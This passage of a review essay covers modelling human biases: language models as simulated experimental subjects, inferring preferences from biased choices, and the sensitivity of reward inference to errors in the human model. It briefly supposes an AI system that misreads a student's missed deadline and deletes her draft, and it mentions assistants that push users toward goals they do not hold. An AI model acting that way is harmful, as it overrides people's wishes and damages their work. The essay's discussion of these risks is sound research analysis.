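GPT-4 also played a film-loving student with a report due in four days and a grade average of 1, 3 or 4.5. The higher the average, the more often GPT-4 chose to write the report on the first day, and the policies trained on its answers showed the same order. The reinforcement learning agent that Coletta and colleagues use for comparison always wrote the report on the first day, but it had no present bias.

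Coletta and colleagues had also told GPT-4 that the grade average measures a student's commitment to academic work, so the link between low grades and delay was partly in the instructions. They also asked only once on which day the student writes. An answer of "day 3" may be a plan that the student made at the start and kept. To show time-inconsistent preferences, they would have had to ask again each day and see whether the student kept postponing.

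When Coletta and colleagues extended the deadline to ten days, students with higher grades were no longer more likely to write on the first day. Most answers fell in the middle. They suspect this is because language models reason poorly over longer periods.

### Has the model read the experiment?

Textbooks describe all these experiments, so GPT-4 might have repeated published results. As a check, Coletta and colleagues offered the simulated five-year-old one sweet now or two bitter melons in two hours, and she took the sweet. She also chose one sweet now over two sweets in two years. Neither choice was in the original study, so the researchers see her answers as a possible sign of reasoning. But when they described a child who disliked bitter tastes and offered her one melon now or two later, she waited, hoping to trade both for something sweet.

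The check makes it unlikely that GPT-4 was repeating one paper, but it can't show whether the answers reflect how children behave or how adults write about children. Coletta and colleagues also argue that memorisation is no drawback, since it helps a model reproduce human behaviour. That is true for behaviour researchers have already measured, but then the modeller can use the published result directly. A simulated subject is most useful in situations nobody has studied, where there is no result to memorise.

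*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) suggests that language models copy human behaviour even from studies that explicitly call it a bias. This makes their answers to standard test questions hard to interpret. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) tests for hyperbolic discounting with a choice between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31, based on a question discussed in a 2002 review. A model that chooses the $110 here but takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow might be applying a general tendency or repeating the answer described in the literature.

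A stronger test keeps the mathematics of a problem and changes the story. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, does this with the dictator game, in which one player offers another a share of some money. In the paper's version, the first player keeps everything if the other refuses, so a purely selfish player offers nothing. Most of the models offered close to half, which implies a stronger dislike of inequality than people usually show in such experiments. Phi 4 justified its offer of 40% by referring to what, according to game theory, people commonly accept. When the researchers presented the same problem as a currency trade, offers generally moved towards zero.

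The models' explanations suggest that the new story worked partly by steering them away from the research literature. But people also give less to anonymous strangers than to people they know, so a more impersonal story could change human choices too. Separating these two effects would require giving both versions of the story to people.

### Steadier than people

Language models reproduce many findings about averages. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) cite a replication of 156 psychology experiments in which language models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects. In their own study, they looked at how decisions vary between people and from round to round.

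GPT-4o and two Claude models acted as sellers in an auction, with 40 simulated sellers per model. Each seller had the age, gender and other characteristics of a real participant and played 60 rounds. In each round, the seller set a reserve price (the lowest price at which the item could be sold) between 0 and 100. The table compares people with GPT-4o.

| Seller | Average reserve price | Standard deviation | Rounds with a sale | Profit per round |
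|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | 23.2 | 76% | 32.8 |
| GPT-4o, no extra instruction | 16.1 | 11.7 | 94% | 33.0 |
| GPT-4o, told to seek risk | 81.6 | 15.0 | 8% | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o, shown 30 rounds of a person's choices | 27.1 | 21.9 | 76% | 33.5 |

Without extra instructions, GPT-4o earned almost exactly what people did, but its prices were lower and much more uniform. In a typical round, people's prices varied as much as random picks from 34 prices would, while GPT-4o's varied as much as random picks from about three. People also kept raising their prices as the number of bidders grew from one to ten, while all three models' prices levelled off after four bidders. In a second task, where sellers decided how many newspapers to order, the models' orders again varied less than people's and stayed closer to the best quantity.

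Telling GPT-4o to seek risk made it behave less like people, because it set prices so high that it rarely sold anything. Its choices came close to people's only when it was given the first 30 rounds of a real person's choices and continued them for another 30. This could still save a modeller work, because the model needed only half of each person's record to approximate the rest. But it requires human data from the same task, which the proposal was meant to avoid collecting.

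### Biases that point the other way

In *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models*, Yee and Sharma tested four models on eight biases, using 24,000 pairings of simulated investors with financial scenarios. They report that the models were less biased than people on most measures. The models' loss aversion λ ranged from 1.12 to 1.90, compared with a human benchmark of 2.25. The top of that range is close to 1.955, the average in Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis, so part of the gap comes from using the older benchmark.

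A longer account of the study, *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters* (2026), shows that the baseline for the comparison with people was itself a profile, which described an analytical investor who decides by expected value. This is a bigger problem, because a model given that description could be expected to show little loss aversion, as this one did. The result doesn't establish how the model would behave without a profile.

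Yee and Sharma also report a "disposition ratio" of 0.01 to 0.21 for the models, compared with 1.6 for people. In their longer account, Yee and Koh define this as the share of winning investments that somebody sells, divided by the share of losing ones. An unbiased investor would have a ratio of 1. By this definition, the models were strongly biased in the opposite direction from people, selling losing investments at least four times as readily as winning ones.

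### Impatience without a pattern

The time preferences measured in language models are even less like those of people. Cook and colleagues gave several models a job-search problem in which an unemployed worker receives a benefit and an offer of a lifelong wage each day. A patient worker turns down low offers in the hope of a better one, so the lowest wage a model accepts reveals its discount factor γ.

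The average γ was between about 0.2 and 0.8, depending on the model and the story. If each step is one day, even a γ of 0.8 cuts the value of a payment a week away to 21%. The people in Enke and colleagues' experiments discounted money by about 4% a month, which is a daily γ of about 0.999. Even when the story stayed the same, the γ estimates for nearly every model had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3. Describing the problem as a job search instead of the sale of a financial asset raised γ by 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1 and lowered it by 0.38 for Phi 4.

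Other studies found similar problems. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the delay and the extra money for waiting, and most of the models tested showed no orderly trade-off between the two. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports extreme and inconsistent discount rates. When the researchers asked models to choose as a heroin user would, one with 4 billion parameters became more impulsive, but an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family became less impulsive when it reasoned step by step. The researchers suspect that the larger model drew on stories of recovery.

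*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Goli and Singh in which language models were less patient than people. Coletta and colleagues' simulated five-year-old was too patient, so a modeller can't correct the answers by making every simulated person more patient.

### Do more capable models imitate people better?

We might expect language models to do worse at standing in for people because developers train them to reason correctly, and many human biases are reasoning errors. Feng and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kitadai and colleagues in which models with stronger reasoning came closer to the theoretical optimum than to the human results. Feng and colleagues also suspect that training on human ratings makes answers less varied, because it favours the answers people rate highly. Yee and Koh add that training texts usually present biases as mistakes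 to avoid.

But better reasoning doesn't reliably remove biases either. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (October 2026) compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models from the same four families. Across 30 test items, the reasoning models were not less biased. They were an estimated 0.03 more biased, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.01 to 0.07. Except on anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it, every model's average answer moved in the opposite direction to the human bias, however much reasoning the researchers allowed. Cook and colleagues likewise found that the reasoning versions of Phi 4 chose less consistently in the job search than the ordinary version.

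A more capable language model might predict human errors that it wouldn't make itself, just as a good chess player can often guess which mistake a beginner will make. GPT-4o's success after seeing 30 rounds of a person's choices suggests that this is possible with enough examples. But the results so far don't show that capability alone is enough, and most come from models well behind the best ones of late 2026.

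### When the profile contains the answer

The most successful imitations often start from a profile that specifies how biased the person should be. In Yee and Koh's study, a profile of an investor who finds losses particularly painful raised λ from 1.12 to 3.00. With suitable wording, a modeller could perhaps produce any value in between. But to choose the wording that matches a group of real investors, the modeller must already know their λ, which is what calibration was meant to measure.

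Yee and Koh report a strong match between language models and people on loss aversion, following the crowd, extending recent trends and anchoring. They define "strong" as within 20% of the human benchmark, but the models' values exceed the benchmark by 33%, 29%, 47% and 56%, respectively. When they put the models' value for extending trends into a simulated market, it produced short-term momentum of 0.18. The value estimated from people produced 0.12, which is closer to the 0.14 in real stock prices.

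They present these profiles as a way to set a parameter and study its effects, rather than as a substitute for human data. That use isn't circular, but a modeller who wants an investor with λ = 3 can also get exactly that value by writing λ = 3 in a formula.

Han, Ma and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim for the method in *Reproducing human biases in route choice using large language models*. They used GPT-5 to simulate 3,000 travellers choosing between a reliable route and a more variable one with the same average travel time, then fitted prospect theory to the choices and got a λ of 1.43. The fitted parameters predicted the choices of real respondents in an earlier study with a total squared error of 0.0682, compared with 0.0812 for parameters estimated from people. The typical error in a route's share of travellers was therefore about 9 percentage points instead of 10, and the test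 covered only four comparisons.

But the travellers came in ten equally common types, and Han and colleagues had made five of them cautious, three roughly neutral and two risk-seeking. The instructions also stated that cautious travellers should prefer predictable routes. When both routes could bring the traveller in early, the cautious types chose the reliable one 90% of the time, the neutral types 69% and the risk-seeking types never, an average of 66% across all types. If three types had been cautious and four risk-seeking, with the same behaviour within each group, the average would have been 48%, and the fitted parameters would have been different. The choice of types therefore determined much of the result.

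GPT-5's choices showed a pattern that the profiles didn't spell out. When both routes risked making the traveller late, the cautious types chose the reliable one only 56% of the time. When the reliable route was certain to make them late, retired workers, the most cautious type, chose it 17% of the time. People also tend to take more risks to avoid a loss, but GPT-5 could have learned this pattern from descriptions of prospect theory.

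A modeller can avoid the circularity by describing people only through facts that don't mention the bias, such as age or occupation. Coletta and colleagues did this with the children's ages, which is the most attractive part of their proposal. But such descriptions often have little effect. Cook and colleagues tested descriptions of 60 fictional people, with jobs, home towns and personalities. The descriptions explained about two-thirds of the variation in one model's offers in the dictator game, but at most 6% in the others'. In the job search, they explained at most about 6% for any model. Binz and colleagues' test with real participants' details, described in the last section, supports the same conclusion.

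A fair test of the method would finalize such descriptions before anyone looked at the human data, then compare the simulated choices with real people's choices in a task not in the literature. It should also include a simple baseline, such as an agent with the average published β or λ, because a language model that can't predict choices better than that agent doesn't solve the calibration problem.

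## What goes wrong when the model of the person is inaccurate?

Every method in the earlier sections leaves some error in the model of a person. How much error a modeller can accept depends on what the model is for. A health app can time its reminders well with a crude model of its user, but a program meant to infer what people want can infer the opposite, even if its model predicts most of their choices.

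### The tempted diner

Suppose Alice values a meal at a vegetarian cafe at 10 and a donut at 5, and discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per step. One donut shop is three steps from her home, and the cafe is six steps away in another direction. At home, the donut is worth 5/4 = 1.25 to her and the meal 10/7, or about 1.43, so she sets off for the cafe. On the way she passes a second donut shop. At its door, the donut is worth 5 and the meal, still two steps away, is worth about 3.3, so she eats the donut. Alice is naive and didn't foresee this when she set off.

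An observer who assumes that people usually choose what they value most will conclude that Alice prefers donuts, but one who allows for temptation will notice that she ignored the nearer donut shop. If the second observer knows that k is 1 and the meal is worth 10, they can infer from her route that a donut is worth between 3.3 and 5.7.

The example is adapted from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015). The paper's program considers many possible diners, who differ in what they value, what they believe, how steeply they discount future rewards and whether they foresee their own preference reversals. It then calculates the probability of each from the observed routes. In one test, the diner ended up at a donut shop twice and at the cafe once, after a detour that avoided temptation. The program gave a 59% probability that she preferred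 the cafe. When its candidates included no time-inconsistent diners, it inferred that she preferred donuts and treated the detour as a random error.

Evans and colleagues had no true answer to compare this with, so they asked 50 people, and 54% thought she preferred the cafe. That is hardly different from an even split, given the margin of error of seven percentage points. When people in another test didn't know how well informed the diner was, they explained similar routes by false beliefs or ordinary preferences more often than by temptation.

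Assuming the wrong bias can also mislead an observer. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because the work takes longer. An AI system that attributed the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

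### When a bias is informative

Suppose an observer wants to know whether a toy is worth two sweets or four to a child, who can have one sweet now or the toy one step later. If her γ is 0.99, she waits in either case, so the observer learns nothing from her choice. If her γ is 0.3, she takes the sweet if the toy is worth two (0.6 after discounting) and waits if it is worth four (1.2). An observer who knows that her γ is 0.3 can tell which from one choice. But an observer who assumes 0.99 and sees her take the sweet will conclude that the toy is worth at most about one sweet.

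Chan and colleagues found both effects in simulations. In one, a driver had to merge into traffic, and a program tried to infer which of four reward functions the driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the program could infer almost nothing from the behaviour. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake when the reward function gave enough weight to speed. The program typically raised the probability of the true reward function from 25% to 50% after observing this short-sighted driver.

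When the program modelled biased people as merely noisy, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. An approximate model of the bias was often enough to avoid this. The program usually did better when it modelled the right bias at the wrong strength, or modelled a short planning window as a low discount factor (γ), than when it modelled the bias as noise. But all the people were simulated, each with a single bias, and real people may have several at once.

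### Learning the bias from data

If the observer doesn't know which bias a person has, a neural network could perhaps learn it, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that this needs further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. They also assume either that the researchers know what the person wants in some of the tasks, or that the person plans almost optimally.

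The test used twelve kinds of simulated people in small grid worlds. The first six kinds were optimal, naive, sophisticated, myopic, overconfident and underconfident, and the other six were the same kinds with softmax noise. The table gives the share of the maximum reward that an agent earned by planning with the inferred reward function.

| Method | Average, all twelve | Optimal person | Naive person | Naive person with noise |
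|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal choices | 67% | 87% | 86% | 53% |
| Network, assumes softmax noise | 80% | 74% | 74% | 77% |
| Network, learns the bias from tasks with known rewards | 90% | 87% | 91% | 99% |
| Network, starts as an optimal planner and then learns the bias | 86% | 89% | 88% | 76% |
| Network, learns the bias without that start | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner, assumes nearly optimal choices | 72% | 98% | 96% | 48% |

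Learning the bias helped on average, but only with one of the extra assumptions. Without them, the network learned almost nothing useful, which is consistent with the impossibility result.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the gain from learning the bias is small compared with the loss from replacing exact planning with a network, since the exact planner scored 98% with an optimal person. This holds for people who choose consistently. With a naive person, the exact planner still scored 96%, although its model was wrong. They suggest that a wrong model can do so well here because the observer only has to find the best location, and a biased person who eventually gets there reveals it. With noisy choices, the exact planner usually did much worse than the networks that learned the bias. In these tests, ignoring noise was a more serious mistake than ignoring naivety.

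### How small does the error have to be?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measured a model's error by its divergence from the person's real behaviour. The divergence is the average, over the person's actions, of the logarithm of the ratio of an action's real probability to its probability under the model. A perfect model has a divergence of 0. With a divergence of 5, the model typically gives the person's actions less than a hundredth of their real probability.

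Their first result is discouraging. If actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, then for any recorded data, a person could differ from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation and still have a reward function very different from the one the observer infers. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data, and real people are unlikely to differ from a model in this way.

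The second result rules out such cases by assuming that the log-probability of each action is a sufficiently curved, single-peaked function of the reward parameters. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch. The expected squared error in the inferred parameters is then at most

(2/c) × divergence

where c is larger when behaviour changes more sharply with the reward. If the observer assumes γ′ instead of the true γ, the divergence is at most

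2AR |γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

where A is the number of actions and R is the largest possible reward. With two actions and R = 1, mistaking a γ of 0.3 for 0.4 gives a limit of about 0.95. Mistaking 0.9 for 0.99 gives 360, which is too high to rule anything out. The guarantee is therefore most useful for very short-sighted people.

In Hong and colleagues' experiments, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. One experiment used recordings of ten people playing the game Lunar Lander, and many of them crashed because they misjudged gravity. As the researchers made the model more like these players, the estimate of where the players were trying to land improved. But this experiment involved inferring only one number, the position of the landing pad.

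In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate treat the whole reward function as unknown and reach much stricter conclusions. An observer can safely get the softmax parameter b wrong, because this only multiplies all the rewards by a constant, which doesn't change which plan is best. Assuming that people always choose optimally is safe only if it is exactly true. With the standard models, any error, however small, in γ or in how actions change the state can make the inferred reward function badly wrong.

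Suppose somebody prefers going for a walk to staying at home by 1 unit of reward, and discounts future rewards by a factor of γ = 0.9 per step. An observer who assumes γ = 0.91 could explain this preference with a reward of −909 for walking and 1,000 one step later, because −909 + 0.91 × 1,000 = 1. With the correct γ, the same rewards give −909 + 0.9 × 1,000 = −9, so a helper who used these rewards with the correct γ would advise the person to stay at home.

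The two papers are compatible. An observer who knows that the penalty for a walk can't be anywhere near 909 can reject this explanation, just as Hong and colleagues' observer could reject every explanation except the position of the landing pad. So how precisely the observer must know γ depends on how much of the reward is unknown.

Another difficulty is that people often get better at a task while the observer is watching. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people whose choices gradually approach the best ones. They prove that an observer can infer the rewards reliably in some settings, but that no such guarantee is possible in others.

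### A patient who gives up

The physical-therapy app of Nofshin and colleagues only has to choose when and how to help, so it doesn't need a complete model of what the patient wants. It can raise the patient's γ for one step, for instance by asking them to imagine a future event as if it were happening now. It can also make a session less unpleasant, for example with a badge or an encouraging message.

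With the rewards from the earlier example (10 for a healed shoulder, −1 per session, 0 for giving up) and sessions that always bring progress, a patient who is m sessions from the goal values continuing at:

10γᵐ − (1 − γᵐ)/(1 − γ)

The table gives this value for a patient with γ = 0.3, who exercises only if it is positive.

| Sessions to go | No help | γ raised to 0.5 | Cost of a session halved |
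|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.0 | +4.0 | +2.5 |
| 2 | −0.4 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| 3 | −1.1 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

With one session to go, the patient doesn't need help. With two, either kind of help works, so the app should use the one that takes less effort. With three, neither works, so helping would be wasted effort. Nofshin and colleagues prove that the best policy in their model always divides into these three ranges, although some may be empty. If helping takes a lot of effort, the app also waits until the patient is closer to the goal.

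They then prove that the model can be wrong about the patient without making the app's decisions worse. If the best policy for a real patient has these three ranges, the simple model can represent that patient as a different one who needs the same help at the same points. For instance, messages might make some patients less willing to exercise. The model can treat these patients as if messages had no effect on them, and the app will stop sending them messages.

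Other errors do matter. In simulations, the researchers compared the app with five alternatives, including ordinary Q-learning and always giving the same kind of help. The table shows the app's score after a few rounds of treatment, then the best alternative's score. Scores closer to zero are better.

| What the model misses | Small error | Large error |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's γ varies at random | −7.8 / −15.8 | −20.7 / −21.2 |
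| The patient's choices are noisy | −7.2 / −16.0 | −24.3 / −23.4 |
| The cost of a session varies at random | −14.5 / −14.4 | −36.0 / −33.4 |
| The real distance to the goal | −21.2 / −15.6 | −35.8 / −24.5 |

The app still worked well with small errors about γ or noisy choices, but large ones removed its advantage. Misjudging the patient's progress was worse, because even with a small error the app did worse than an alternative. When the burden of a session varied, even a program given the patient's true parameters did poorly, so a real app might do better if it tracked things that affect this burden, such as mood.

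These results come from simulated patients who could have reached the goal with ideal help, and each test involved only one kind of error. The model also leaves out hyperbolic discounting and the way repeated messages lose their effect. An app that misunderstood the goal itself could push people, such as the earlier gym member who gets no benefit from exercise, towards something they don't want. Nofshin and colleagues would therefore use such an app only for people who already have a long-term goal, and say it must not change that goal.

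### Simulated markets and households

A simulated economy can produce the right totals with the wrong people in it. Evans and Ganesh (2024), in *Learning and Calibrating Heterogeneous Bounded Rational Market Behaviour with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent a habit and a cost of thinking, which it pays for departing from that habit. In a single decision, the probability of an action is then proportional to

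q × e^(value/cost)

where q is the probability of that action under the agent's habit. If the better of two options is worth 1 more than the other and the cost is 0.5, an agent with no habit chooses the better option 88% of the time. An agent whose habit is to choose it 10% of the time does so 45% of the time.

The researchers draw each agent's cost from a normal distribution instead of estimating it individually. They fit only the distribution's mean and spread to data, so a simulation of 100 agents needs two fitted numbers instead of 100. The resulting model predicted people's decisions in controlled experiments considerably better than models with rational agents did.

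The agents must also learn alongside others with the same kinds of limits. In rock-paper-scissors, a player trained only against perfect opponents plays each move a third of the time. The best response to somebody who always plays scissors is always to play rock, but this player has never had a chance to learn that. Adding noise to rational agents after training therefore gives the wrong behaviour for the whole population.

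A model can also reproduce one fact about people's behavior while being wrong about its cause. In *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior*, Kaplowitz (2025) tries to explain two findings about American households. During the COVID-19 recession, unemployed households that previously had little savings spent 53% of their extra benefits within a month, while those that previously had more spent 29%, although neither group was short of cash at the time. Other research found that people with more past experience of unemployment spend less than others with the same income and wealth.

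A modeller who knew only the first finding might give the poorer households a lower β. These households would then spend more of any extra money, but they would also spend more in general, which contradicts the second finding. Making households expect more unemployment would reduce their general spending, but they would also spend less of any extra money, which contradicts the first finding.

The households in Kaplowitz's model discount exponentially, so they have no present bias. They start with the rational estimate of what savings are worth and revise it by Q-learning over 50 quarters. Most of the model's other parameters come from earlier economic studies. In the September 2026 version of the paper, households that previously had little savings spend 50% of extra benefits, while the others spend 34%. Households with more past unemployment spend less in general, as in the data.

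The result depends on how fast households learn and for how long. In the main version, the learning rate falls over time, and in long simulations the households seem to drift back towards rational behaviour. The size of the gap may also have changed as Kaplowitz revised the model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts it at about 20 percentage points, while the September version gives 16, compared with 24 in the data. The survey also describes a second model in which households learn differently but again spend a large share of extra income, which is some evidence that the general pattern doesn't depend on one design. Laboratory estimates of the learning rate vary too much between tasks to determine the exact size of the gap.

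*Economic World Model* (2026) describes training household policies to copy recorded choices, then adjusting the economy's parameters to match macroeconomic data. This avoids setting a bias or a learning rate for each household, but the second step could hide errors in the first. For example, if the simulated households save too much, the adjustment might offset this by lowering returns, and the mistake would appear only when a new economic policy changed how people save.

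### An assistant's attitude to risk

When an AI system acts for a user, errors in its model of the user can lead directly to bad decisions. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a popular restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. Both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the popular one. Nate takes the chance, while Kate goes to the mediocre restaurant, where she is certain of a table. An assistant that knew their tastes and the odds, but not their attitudes to risk, couldn't choose correctly for both.

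The simplest design would be to build in a formal theory, such as expected utility. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue against treating any such theory as the truth about users. One reason is the Allais paradox, named after the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that

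0.11 u($1 million) > 0.10 u($5 million)

and the second implies the opposite. No utility function for money can produce both choices.

Replacing expected utility with prospect theory isn't enough. With the 1992 parameters, an agent makes the second choice as most people do but not the first, because it values the gamble as highly as a certain $1.58 million. An assistant with these parameters would therefore gamble with money that most users would rather keep.

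Clatterbuck and colleagues instead consider learning each user's attitude to risk. The assistant could copy the user's past choices, follow instructions about how cautious to be, or learn a model of the user's preferences from their answers to questions. How well these methods work depends heavily on the data. They conclude that hypothetical choices between lotteries don't predict real choices well and that different ways of asking give inconsistent results. This fits the low agreement between measures of risk-taking described earlier. As a starting point, they suggest sorting users into broad risk categories without training a model.

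An assistant that learns without a formal theory of the person still needs assumptions. Somebody who avoids a popular restaurant may dislike risk, underestimate the chance of getting a table, or be tired, and an assistant that copies the choice would repeat it in all three cases.

Even an assistant that perfectly copied the user's attitude to risk might be the wrong design. Clatterbuck and colleagues contrast a proxy, which shares the user's attitude to risk, with a design more like an off-the-shelf tool, whose attitude the developer sets or limits. A proxy for a reckless user would be reckless too, and other people could bear the losses. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare the choice to the rules for people who act on behalf of others. A personal assistant mostly follows the client's wishes, while a lawyer must also obey professional standards.
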